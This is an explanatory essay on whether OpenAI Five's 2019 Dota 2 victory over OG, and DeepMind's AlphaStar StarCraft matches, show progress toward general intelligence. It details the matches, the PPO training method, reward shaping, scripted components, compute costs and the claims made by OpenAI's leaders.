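# Game benchmarks as evidence of progress toward AGI: what a win over professional esports teams does and does not show

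## The games, the matches and the inference drawn from them

OpenAI Five was a computer program that played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five players. On 13 April 2019, in San Francisco, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the project's technical paper, describes OpenAI Five as the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esport, meaning a video game with professional teams, tournaments and prize money. OpenAI, the laboratory that built the program, began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), and press reports of the match mentioned that aim alongside the win.

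AGI means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks a capable human can, including tasks nobody built it for. Reporters in 2019 used the term more loosely. Vanian (2019), in *Eye on A.I*, a Fortune newsletter, defined it as "the point at which computers are as smart as humans", while Synced's *Humans Call GG! OpenAI Five Bots Beat Top Pros OG in Dota* (2019) referred to a multitude of tasks within one general system. Including tasks nobody built the system for matters a good deal with games, because a program that plays one game superbly is doing what its builders designed it to do.

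### Why researchers test AI on games

A benchmark is a fixed, scored task that researchers use to compare systems or track progress. Games make convenient benchmarks because the rules are explicit, every match ends in a result, and programs can be measured against strong human players. A computer can also run many copies of a game at once, so a program can practice far more than any person could. OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five averaged 250 years of play per day.

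That volume of practice suits reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that raise it. Training produces a policy, a function (in these programs a neural network) that turns what the system has observed into its next action. In self-play, the system practises against current and past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

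Plaat (2026) recounts in *Learning to Play* that Go became the new grand test after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1. Specialists had thought that level of play was at least ten years away. Plaat writes that audiences at the lectures that followed wanted to know "whether computers finally had become intelligent".

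In chess and Go, players take turns and can see the whole board. Advocates of video games as benchmarks argued that these games were closer to ordinary life. OpenAI (2018), introducing its five-player system that June, wrote that complex video games begin to capture the "messiness and continuous nature of the real world".

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Valve, an American games company, released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five hold bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a structure called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other side's. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. Three paths lined with defensive towers run between the bases, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps continually march down them. A player who lands the killing blow on a creep earns gold. Players also earn gold by killing enemy heroes and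 destroying buildings. Gold buys items that make a hero stronger, and a hero who dies returns at base after a delay. Much of the strategy is deciding when to fight. A team can collect gold now and fight later with better equipment, or force fights early while the opponents are still weak.

Before play begins, the teams choose their heroes in a draft, and each hero can be chosen only once. The full game had 117 heroes when Berner and colleagues described it. Because heroes' abilities combine with and counter one another, a team can leave the draft already at a disadvantage. The hero pool, the set of heroes open to both teams, held 17 in the match against OG.

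A Dota 2 team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to infer where its five opponents are and what they intend. Matches last about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times a match, which Berner and colleagues compare with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. At each decision it had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, depending on the hero, compared with around 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go.

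Those figures overstate the difficulty of Dota 2, at least in part. As OpenAI acknowledged in 2018, most single actions in the game, such as ordering a hero to walk somewhere, have little effect on their own. Almost every move in Go is strategic, so twenty thousand decisions in Dota 2 are not equivalent to twenty thousand moves in Go. The difficulty comes more from delay. A choice in the fifth minute may bring a benefit only in the thirtieth, after thousands of other actions, and the learner has to work out which of them produced it.

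StarCraft II, from Blizzard Entertainment, is usually a contest between two individuals. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Zerg or Protoss) and starts with a few workers, who gather resources to pay for buildings. The buildings produce soldiers, machines and further technology. A player soon has to run an economy and command an army at the same time, sometimes giving orders to hundreds of units and buildings. The map is again mostly hidden, so players send scouts. A game can take up to an hour. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the company's StarCraft program, compared the game to rock-paper-scissors in that no single strategy beats all others.

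A Dota 2 player controls one hero and coordinates with four teammates, while a StarCraft player controls a whole army alone. Hand speed therefore matters more in StarCraft. Berner and colleagues treat reaction time as the key measure of dexterity in Dota 2, and actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player gives in a minute, as the key measure in StarCraft.

### The matches, 2017 to 2019

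The table gives the main results in order, with the program's games first in each score.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2017 | OpenAI's one-on-one bot | Dendi | Public | Won a best-of-three |
| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Former professionals and commentators | Public | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team Secret | Private | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming | Public | 0–1 |
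| 23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team of Chinese stars | Public | 0–1 |
| 5 October 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team Lithium | Private | 3–0 |
| 12 December 2018 | AlphaStar | TLO | Private | 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | AlphaStar | MaNa | Private | 5–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | OpenAI Five | SG Esports | Private | 4–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | AlphaStar, new version | MaNa | Public | 0–1 |
| 1 February 2019 | OpenAI Five | Alliance | Private | 3–0 |
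| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG | Public | 2–0 |

OpenAI started with one-on-one matches, a much smaller problem than the full game because there are no teammates to coordinate with. The bot it announced in *Dota 2* (2017) beat Dendi, a Ukrainian professional, on the main stage of The International, the game's annual world championship. Several other leading professionals had failed to beat it during the preceding week. OpenAI described the bot as a step toward systems that accomplish "well-defined goals in messy, complicated situations involving real humans".

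The five-player program followed in 2018. By June it was beating amateur and semi-professional teams under heavy restrictions, and on 5 August it played five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018), reporting on the event the next day, placed the five players in the 99.95th percentile of Dota players. The program won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the program's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose a bad combination. Before play began, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, and it lost. The human players were the same as in the second game, so the loss gives some idea of how much a Dota 2 result can depend on the draft.

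Two and a half weeks later, at The International, the program lost twice. paiN Gaming, which beat it first, was one of the top 18 teams in the world but had already been eliminated from the tournament. The Chinese players who beat it the next day had average career winnings of about $1 million. The games lasted about 52 and 46 minutes, and according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both.

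OpenAI kept training the same program for almost eight more months. In that period it won all ten of its listed private games against professional teams, and then it beat OG. The first game lasted 38 minutes and was competitive for much of that time, while the second lasted 21. According to Synced, the program led by 25,000 gold and 31 kills after 18 minutes of the second game, a gap rarely seen in professional play, and OG surrendered soon afterwards. Even the OpenAI researcher Jonathan Raiman had expected more back and forth. OpenAI called the match the first time an AI had beaten esports professionals on a livestream, which holds only if one excludes its own bot's earlier public win over Dendi in the one-on-one game.

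AlphaStar, by contrast, won its big matches first and lost in public afterward. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates the first match to 12 December 2018, when the program won five straight games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional Zerg player who was playing Protoss. A week later, after more training, it won five straight against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist and one of the strongest players in the world. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019. That day, MaNa beat a newer version in a live game. This version had to move the game's camera as a human does, and DeepMind pointed out that it was a prototype with only seven days of training.

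Later in 2019, a revised AlphaStar played people online in the full game. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. That is still short of beating the world's best players.

### From a win to general intelligence

OpenAI had put the reasoning on paper before its program had beaten any professional team. The June 2018 announcement listed what "a Dota-playing AI must master": long stretches of time, a partly hidden map, and very large ranges of possible actions and observations. The hope, OpenAI wrote, was that systems able to solve such games "will be highly general, with applications outside of games". DeepMind drew up a similar list for StarCraft II. Spelled out, with OpenAI Five as the example, the argument runs like this:

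1. To play Dota 2 at a professional level, a player needs certain abilities, among them planning many minutes ahead, working out what unseen opponents are doing, and cooperating with teammates.
2. OpenAI Five beat the best professional team in the world.
3. So OpenAI Five has those abilities.
4. Those abilities are part of general intelligence.
5. So AGI is nearer.

Any claim that the match was a milestone on the way to AGI must rely on something like this inference, though few people would state it so baldly. The inference is plausible at first reading, and it depends on several assumptions.

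One assumption behind the inference is that anything able to win must have the abilities a human needs to win. People associated good chess with judgment and insight, but Deep Blue won with a search function that looked ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function that scored the positions it reached. Plaat, who spent his early career on programs of this kind, remembers wondering, "Could intelligence be so simple?" The result of the match is consistent both with Deep Blue having a piece of intelligence and with chess never having required what people thought it did. Finding out whether a program plans therefore requires examining how it plays, in addition to counting its wins.

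The argument also depends on its first two lines referring to the same game. Professionals choose from more than a hundred heroes, but OG lost a match limited to 17. If some of the listed abilities are needed mainly in the full game, a win in the smaller one is weaker evidence of them.

The word "ability" is also ambiguous. A person who plans well can usually carry some of that skill from a game to a holiday or a building project. A program might plan ten minutes ahead with 17 heroes on one map, all familiar to it, and be unable to plan anything else. Both are planning, but only the first is obviously a part of general intelligence. Researchers use the term "transfer" for applying a skill or method from one task to another. Without some evidence of transfer, the inference from playing Dota 2 to general intelligence rests on using the same word for different abilities.

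Finally, "nearer" can mean two things. The win may have contributed something that later systems would build on, or it may have shown that existing methods were stronger than researchers had believed. OpenAI leaned toward the second reading in 2018, when it wrote that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit". Its researchers had expected long games to require new ideas, but found that a known algorithm worked when run at a large enough scale. Such a surprise can reasonably change a forecast even if nobody uses the program again.

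### The system and the method

The five steps are about OpenAI Five, a particular trained program, but much of what its makers said after the win was about the procedure that produced it. People often confuse claims about the program with claims about the procedure, and the two kinds of claim need different evidence.

The trained program was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Its input was a list of some 16,000 values describing a Dota 2 match, and its output was a Dota 2 command. It could not be asked to play chess or summarise a letter, because it had no way of receiving the request. Any evidence that it was even slightly generally intelligent therefore has to come from within the game, from how it handled tactics, heroes or teammates that it had not met in training. Berner and colleagues wrote that beating the champions in one high-stakes match showed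 a very high level of skill, but did not prove a broad understanding of the challenges that human players can present.

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" makes claims mainly about the method. It says the win demonstrated that self-play reinforcement learning "can achieve superhuman performance on a difficult task". It also hypothesizes that the same methods could solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams (one in which one side's gain is the other's loss), provided that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies in parallel. Many games meet these conditions, but most of what people do for a living does not, because it has no opposing team and no fast, accurate simulator.

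Others involved with the two projects went further, and they too spoke mostly about the method. "We prove that reinforcement learning doesn't have to be narrow," Raiman told Synced. Vanian reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, told reporters the win helped show AI's promise in other tasks, such as controlling a robotic hand. DeepMind's researchers likewise described their learning methods as general-purpose and "in principle applicable to other complex domains".

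Testing the method means applying the same procedure to a different problem, training a new network, and recording how much computing, simulated experience and hand-written work it needed. The verdict on the method may differ from the verdict on the program. The method could work well on robots even if the Dota 2 network it produced fails when an eighteenth hero is added, or it could produce an unbeatable Dota 2 network and still work only on problems where practice is very easy to generate.

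OpenAI's wording shifted between the trained program and the method used to train it. In June 2018, it hoped that "systems which solve complex video games" would be general, which sounds like a claim about trained programs. OpenAI ended the same announcement by saying that it would ultimately judge its Dota system by "its application to real-world tasks". A network that takes only Dota 2 data as input has no such application, so the sentence makes sense only if "system" means the training software and the algorithm it ran.

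## How OpenAI Five was built and trained

A training algorithm cannot work directly on a goal like "play Dota 2 well". OpenAI's engineers had to turn it into numbers for the program to read, actions to choose from and a score to raise, and how they did this strongly affected what the program could learn. This was most of the work. In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator about the 2017 one-on-one bot, the OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor put the machine-learning science at perhaps a few person-weeks, with nearly all the rest being engineering.

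### Inputs and actions

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so one step lasted 0.133 seconds.

At each step, the program read about 16,000 values directly from the game software, most of which described individual units. The input had room for 189 heroes, creeps, buildings and other objects, and it included each one's position, attack damage and movement speed, along with its health over the last 16 steps. For heroes, it also included level, abilities and items. The program received no current information about enemies hidden from its team. When an enemy hero walked out of sight, the input repeated the hero's last visible values and included the time since it was last seen.

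Berner and colleagues say they did not use the screen image because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because rendering every frame of every training game would have required many times more computing power. The win over OG is therefore not evidence that the program could interpret images.

To act, the network first picked a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. Depending on that choice, it then picked a target from the 189 units, a spot on a nine-by-nine grid, and which of the next four frames to act on. With at most 30 primary actions, that makes 30 × 4 × 189 × 81, or 1,837,080 combinations, most of them meaningless. Berner and colleagues got their much lower range of 8,000 to 80,000 by counting the actions available in the two games against OG. Most of that number comes from the choice of target. Hand-written filters removed primary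 actions that could not work at that moment, such as casting a spell that was still recharging, and left 8.1 on average.

### The network

About 84% of the network's 159 million parameters were in a single LSTM (long short-term memory) layer with 4,096 units. An LSTM keeps internal numbers and updates them at every step, so earlier observations can affect later actions. A Dota 2 program needs some form of memory because the current observation does not show where the enemy team was heading a minute ago.

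A separate copy of the network controlled each of the five heroes. The copies shared the same parameters but kept separate memories, and an extra input to each copy identified its hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map, so the five copies received almost the same observations. The network also pooled part of the processed input across all five copies.

The commentator Blitz, whom OpenAI quoted in June 2018, said the team felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". Some of this teamwork came from the design, because the five players were copies of one policy and received nearly the same data. Human teammates have different habits and have to guess or ask what the others intend. The copies still had to learn which joint attacks worked, but cooperating was easier for them than it is for professionals.

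### Proximal Policy Optimization

The network started with random parameters, and OpenAI trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm a year before the five-player project began in earnest.

The policy assigns a probability to every available action and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A second output of the same network, the value estimate, predicts how much reward is still to come. After a stretch of play, the algorithm calculates each action's advantage, written A, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the value estimate had predicted. Training makes actions with a positive A more likely in similar situations and actions with a negative A less likely.

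The difficulty is deciding how far to move. The data come from the old policy, and a large change can leave the new policy in situations the data do not cover, where it may play terribly. PPO limits the change with a ratio, r, which is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. Training then maximises

L = average of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" moves r to the nearer limit whenever it falls outside the range. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the range ran from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old policy cast a certain spell 10% of the time, and the spell worked better than expected. Raising the probability to 12% improves L, but raising it any further adds nothing. For a spell that went badly, the gain stops at 8%. Taking the minimum of the two terms keeps the limit from protecting mistakes. If an update has made a good action much less likely, the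 unclipped term is the smaller one, and there is still a full incentive to put the error right.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any limit, it was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random.

Two smaller terms complete the objective. One trains the value estimate, and the other gives a bonus for varied actions, to keep the policy from settling early on a mediocre strategy. The objective contains nothing specific to Dota 2 or to games. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same clipped formula as background for a new method of training language models.

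### The reward

OpenAI wanted a program that won matches, but a win or a loss gives little indication of which of some 20,000 steps mattered. The team therefore wrote a shaped reward, which also pays for intermediate results that players generally regard as good. These are some of the entries that Berner and colleagues list:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
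| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |

The penalty for a kill keeps the total reward from getting too large, because a kill also brings gold and experience, which are already rewarded generously.

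OpenAI then adjusted these rewards in three ways. It subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so that both teams could not gain at once by, for example, collecting gold without fighting. A setting called team spirit controlled how much teammates shared one another's rewards. Finally, all rewards except the one for winning shrank as the match went on, falling to 60% of their value every ten minutes. Heroes are much stronger late in a match and collect rewards faster, so training would otherwise have concentrated on the final stages. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks earned about 1.3, while a win still earned 5.

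Berner and colleagues call the extra reward signals, or shaping, important for successful training. In a small experiment, they trained a network with rewards for winning and losing only. It reached a skill rating of 155, though it needed much more play to get there than a network with the usual reward. The rating, TrueSkill, is computed from results between programs. On their scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written bot that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. A gap of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80% of the time. OpenAI had seen something similar with its one-on-one bot, which trained about ten times more slowly on wins and losses alone and stopped improving at a semi-professional level.

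Reward shaping was not strictly necessary for learning to play, but nobody has shown that the program could have reached OG's level without it. People supplied some, but not all, of the judgment about what is worth pursuing in Dota 2. For example, the one-on-one bot learned creep blocking, which means walking in front of one's own creeps to slow them down, from a reward written for it. A two-against-two model later learned it without such a reward, after a team member went on vacation and left it training.

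### Self-play

According to OpenAI, the heroes wandered around the map in the first games of self-play. Within hours they were collecting gold in the lanes, and within days they were using basic human strategies.

The newest version played itself in 80% of the games and an older version in the other 20%. Playing older versions was meant to prevent what the team called strategy collapse. A program that plays only against its latest version may learn a narrow trick and then a counter to it, but lose the ability to handle other strategies. The system chose older versions by score and lowered a version's score whenever the current one beat it, so over time it favored opponents that could still win.

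Self-play does not guarantee enough variety, so OpenAI added more by hand. In March 2017, an early agent beat other bots but "got confused against humans". It began beating people only after the team randomised the units' health, speed and starting level during training. For OpenAI Five, the team also randomised the hero line-ups and varied the health of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Early versions always lost to Roshan and learned to avoid him, so the team made him weak in some games, which let the program learn that killing him was worthwhile.

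One of these additions was a response to the heroes crowding into a single lane. The team assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving, but a later test by Berner and colleagues found little benefit.

The program never imitated recorded human games. The only human data in the system were statistics on which items players usually buy for each hero. OpenAI used these statistics to vary the equipment in training.

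### How far ahead training looked

The machines running the games sent their data for training every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, because in earlier versions that waited for a match to finish, the data was several hours out of date. Within each of these pieces, corrections to the network's memory went back only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019, *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*).

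The value estimate connects these short pieces to a long match by standing in, at the end of each piece, for all the reward still to come. Suppose that destroying a tower in the tenth minute makes a win in the thirtieth more likely. Training first raises the estimates for positions just before the win, then for the positions leading up to them. After many updates, the estimates for positions in the tenth minute rise too, and the actions that destroy the tower have a positive advantage.

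How much a distant reward counts depends on the discount factor, γ, a number slightly below 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. Berner and colleagues convert this into a horizon in game time:

H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is 0.133 / (1 − 0.9993) = 190 seconds, or about three minutes. (The paper's figure of 180 seconds differs because 0.9993 is rounded.) A reward three minutes away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward six minutes away, beyond the horizon, still counts for about 14%.

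To test whether a longer horizon helped, the team took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the starting agent, up to the longest the team tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains got smaller. OpenAI Five ended with γ = 1 − 1/6300, a horizon of 14 minutes. According to OpenAI, the longest setting in the original PPO paper halved a reward's weight for every 0.5 seconds of delay. OpenAI Five's final setting halved it about every ten minutes.

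Berner and colleagues conclude that the optimisation could assign credit correctly over those spans. This is a reasonable reading of the win rates, but it is a claim about training. A policy can act in ways that bring benefits ten minutes later without representing anything that far ahead, just as people can follow a good habit without remembering the reason for it. During play, the program computed each action directly from the observation and its memory, rather than searching through possible futures as Deep Blue had.

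To look for plans in OpenAI Five's memory, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski trained small additional networks to predict coming events, such as which building a hero would help to attack, from the LSTM's internal numbers. In tests on 1,000 games, the predictions improved and reached further ahead as OpenAI Five's training progressed, and the researchers report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, they stopped predicting an attack once an enemy hero came back to defend.

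This is better evidence of foresight than the match score because it comes from inside the program, but it is not conclusive. The same technique also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, which were not OpenAI Five's plans. The memory held information about what was likely to happen next, some of which may have been intention and some only forecast. In both cases, 30 to 90 seconds is well short of the 14-minute horizon and of the match-long strategies that had made Dota 2 attractive as a test.

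### What people scripted

Some decisions never reached the network. Berner and colleagues list four that fixed rules still made when the program beat OG:

- the order in which each hero improved its abilities
- which items each hero bought, and in what order
- which items a hero kept ready for use and which it held in reserve
- the movements of the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes

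The policy also did not choose the heroes. In training, the network had learned to estimate its chance of winning from the first moments of a match, and OpenAI computed this estimate for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of line-ups from the 17 heroes. A separate program then used these estimates in a look-ahead search, of the kind chess programs use, to find the pick that left the opponents' best reply as weak as possible.

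The scripts were mostly left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gave the network control of more actions over time, but this could make it play worse. When the network first took over buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, it used buyback worse than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began adapting to games in which everyone misused it. The team had to introduce the change gradually, in a growing share of the training games. Berner and colleagues think the program would have played better with no scripts, but it was already beating the best humans, so they saw no reason to remove the rest.

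Item purchases matter most for judging the win, since they are a large part of strategy in Dota 2. They also affected which situations the program experienced in training. In the Y Combinator interview, OpenAI's Greg Brockman described how a professional called Pajkatt beat the one-on-one bot in 2017 by buying an item early that the bot had never encountered in training. The fix relied on people finding the gap and adding that purchase to the hand-written list, after which the bot learned the rest through further training.

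### Surgery

Both the game and the program changed during the ten months of training. Valve released new versions of Dota 2 with new items and altered heroes. OpenAI kept adding inputs and actions, and in August 2018 it doubled the size of the LSTM. Such changes can alter the shape of the network so that the old parameters no longer fit. The usual response is to restart training from scratch, but OpenAI would then have discarded months of expensive training every couple of weeks.

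OpenAI's alternative, which it called surgery, was to build a new network that played exactly as the old one did and then continue training. The simplest case is adding an input. Part of the network multiplies a list of inputs x by a table of weights W to get y = Wx. The engineers lengthen x to include the new information and add columns of zeros to W. The new inputs are multiplied by zero, so y and the program's play stay the same. If the new information is useful, training moves those weights away from zero.

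The team could not double the size of the LSTM while exactly preserving the network's behavior, because new units with all-zero weights would have stayed identical to one another. It used small random weights instead, making them as large as it could without hurting play. Removing anything was even harder, and the final network still had several obsolete inputs that OpenAI had fixed at constant values.

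Raiman, Zhang and Dennison later automated identifying which parameters could be kept (*Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, 2019). When they added 12 inputs per hero to the network that played OG, they could keep 98.68% of the parameters.

OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries. One of the last game updates came eight days before the match with OG, and Berner and colleagues say they could not have moved to it without continuing to train the existing agent. The network kept its skill because the game stayed almost the same and engineers decided by hand how to fit each change in, so surgery is different from transfer to a new task.

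### Compute and the second run

By the day of the match, training had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of computation over 180 days of actual training within the ten months. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, so the total is roughly 7 × 10²² operations. OpenAI estimated 8 petaflop/s-days for the one-on-one bot and 35 for the version that beat the former professionals in August 2018.

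The compute figure counts only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Running the games and choosing actions in them accounted for about 30% each. At its largest, the system used 172,800 processor cores just to run Dota 2. The figure also omits abandoned experiments, and Berner and colleagues advise taking it "with a large grain of salt".

OpenAI credits the scale of training as the main reason OpenAI Five won in April 2019 after losing at The International in August 2018. The winning version was trained with eight times as much compute and beat the August version in 99.9% of games. That percentage somewhat overstates the improvement, since the games used a newer edition of Dota 2 on which only the later version had trained.

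OpenAI Five needed so many games partly because it learned so little from each one. In small-scale tests, using each piece of data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the network from becoming competent at all. Using data even a few minutes old also slowed training noticeably. The system therefore trained on a constant supply of new games, about 45,000 years of play in total, and used each moment about once.

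After the match, OpenAI trained a second network, called Rerun, from scratch using the final code and the final version of the game. Training took two months, from May to July 2019, and used 150±5 petaflop/s-days of compute. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the version of OpenAI Five that had finished training in April, and it was still improving when the team stopped.

Rerun is good evidence that the first result came from the method rather than from a lucky accident in ten months of improvised changes, because a clean run did better with a fifth of the computation. It also shows that surgery held the original back, since the much-altered agent had levelled off at a lower standard. But OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because its inputs, reward and settings came from what the team had learned in those ten months. Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days therefore cover only the computation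 needed to repeat the result, and leave out the computation used to find it.

The second run also needed human intervention. Every item was available from the start, including Divine Rapier, a powerful sword that falls to the ground when its owner dies. The sword caused the program to play steadily worse. When the team repeated the experiment with the sword banned, the program kept improving.

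## The case that the win was progress toward general intelligence

The strongest advocates of the view that the win was progress toward general intelligence worked at OpenAI or helped fund it. They stood to gain from being believed, but they also knew the system better than anyone else, and they made some of the same arguments in private emails as on stage.

### How hard the game is

After OpenAI's bot beat Dendi in August 2017, Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair and one of its donors, tweeted that esports were "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go". Morris (2017) quoted the tweet in *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer* and pointed out that the bot had played only one-on-one.

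In June 2018, OpenAI wrote that describing a chess position takes about 70 values, while its program for five-player Dota received 20,000 at every step. Such comparisons depend heavily on how one counts. Berner and colleagues used a different encoding and put chess at about 1,000 values and the final Dota program at 16,000, which cuts the ratio from nearly 300 to 16.

Greg Brockman made a better argument than the one based on the size of the input. In an interview for GameDaily's *Games Pushing AI to New Heights*, he described the real world as a "very, very complicated game with many degrees of freedom". He said that a program playing Dota cannot simply search through possible futures, so it has to use something like intuition. This partly answers the objection based on Deep Blue, because a program that wins a game too large to search must have some other way of judging a situation. Such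 judgment is closer to what people once thought chess required.

Brockman went further in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, his speech before the match with OG. He told the audience that people think of computers as machines that cannot innovate, be creative or truly understand, but "to play Dota, you need to do all these things". He said this before the first game, so it was a claim about what Dota demands of any player.

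OpenAI also pointed to how the program played. In 2018, it repeatedly gave up its own heroes' safest lane in exchange for control of the enemy's safe lane. Professionals had adopted this tactic only in the previous few years, and the commentator Blitz said he had learned it from a professional team after eight years of play. The program found it without seeing any human games. Yet Blitz rated the program only about average at last-hitting, the basic skill of landing the killing blow on a creep. OpenAI saw this as a sign that the program was optimising over a long horizon, because controlling the map often means giving up gold now for an advantage later. The hand-written reward function probably helped, though. It gave every hero on the team a reward when a tower fell, so the program benefited from attacking towers long before doing so helped win the match.

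In an exhibition at the OG event, commentators played on mixed teams with heroes that OpenAI Five controlled. The program had trained only alongside copies of itself, and OpenAI had assumed that it would need dedicated training to cooperate with people. It cooperated without any, although OpenAI called the ability rudimentary. One of the commentators, Sheever, said of a computer-controlled teammate that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". Because the program had not practised with human teammates, the exhibition is evidence of flexibility, but the evidence is modest because the game and heroes were familiar.

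The argument from difficulty is most persuasive when it concerns specific obstacles. Researchers in 2018 knew that several features of the real world gave learning programs trouble, including long delays before a reward and opponents who are out of sight. Berner and colleagues expect such challenges to become "increasingly central to more capable AI systems". A program that handles all of them at once, even in one game, shows that they need not stop reinforcement learning.

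### A known algorithm at a larger scale

OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it seemed out of reach of existing algorithms, and hoped that such a problem would force the team to invent better ones. The team expected to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets intermediate goals, such as taking a tower, and another part works out the individual moves. PPO, which has no such layers, turned out to be enough. After the match, OpenAI wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

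This matters for AGI because it suggests that progress may depend on giving existing algorithms more computation, which a laboratory can plan and pay for, rather than on new ideas, whose arrival nobody can predict. In *OpenAI Five intro*, a speech at the August 2018 match, Brockman said that the computation available for AI had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown almost elevenfold a year. He compared the size of the program's neural networks to that of an ant's brain, implying that they had plenty of room to grow.

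In his 2019 speech, Brockman argued that the method was general purpose because "our learning code doesn't know it's meant for Dota". This is true of PPO, the learning algorithm, but the reward, the input list and the scripted item purchases were specific to Dota.

Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder and later its chief executive, wrote in the June 2018 blog post *Reinforcement Learning Progress* that deep reinforcement learning could solve extremely hard problems given enough computing power and "a really good simulated environment that captures the problem you're solving". He expected the approach to become "an important step on the road towards general intelligence".

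More computation helped OpenAI's Dota bots improve, though accounts of how much differ. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, Brockman testified that the first bot had trained on 16 processor cores. According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2*, he said that the team doubled the number of cores every week and the bot became twice as good each time. It is hard to know what "twice as good" measures, and the experiments that Berner and colleagues published show smaller returns. When they processed eight times as much data in each training update, the program reached a given skill rating about 2.5 times as fast. Still, larger updates kept speeding up training throughout the range they tried.

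The most precise statement of how far the method might extend is the paper's hypothesis that the same methods could solve any continuous, zero-sum, two-team game that can run in parallel at scale. OpenAI Five's training used most of these conditions. Subtracting the enemy team's reward from each hero's makes sense only in a zero-sum game. Self-play is simple with two teams because the program needs only a copy of itself to practise against. With three or more, the weaker teams can combine against the strongest, and good play depends on who allies with whom.

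The program needed 45,000 years of play, which required running many copies of the game in parallel. A video game is its own simulator, so the program practices in the same environment in which it competes. Someone who wanted to train a program to run a hospital would first have to build a simulated hospital, and the program would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

Within those conditions, the hypothesis is very broad, as "any" includes games that nobody has invented yet. It is also hard to refute, because Berner and colleagues set no limit on computation, so a supporter could always blame a failed attempt on using too little. They also don't say how much of the human work behind OpenAI Five each new game would need. Each new game would normally require training a new network, so even if the hypothesis is right, the result would be many specialised programs.

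Connecting two-team games to AGI takes another argument. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave one in a June 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk. Under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI", Sutskever wrote that competitors of equal ability always give each other the right level of challenge, whether they are children or superintelligences. He concluded that the solution to self-play is "to become more and more intelligent, without bound".

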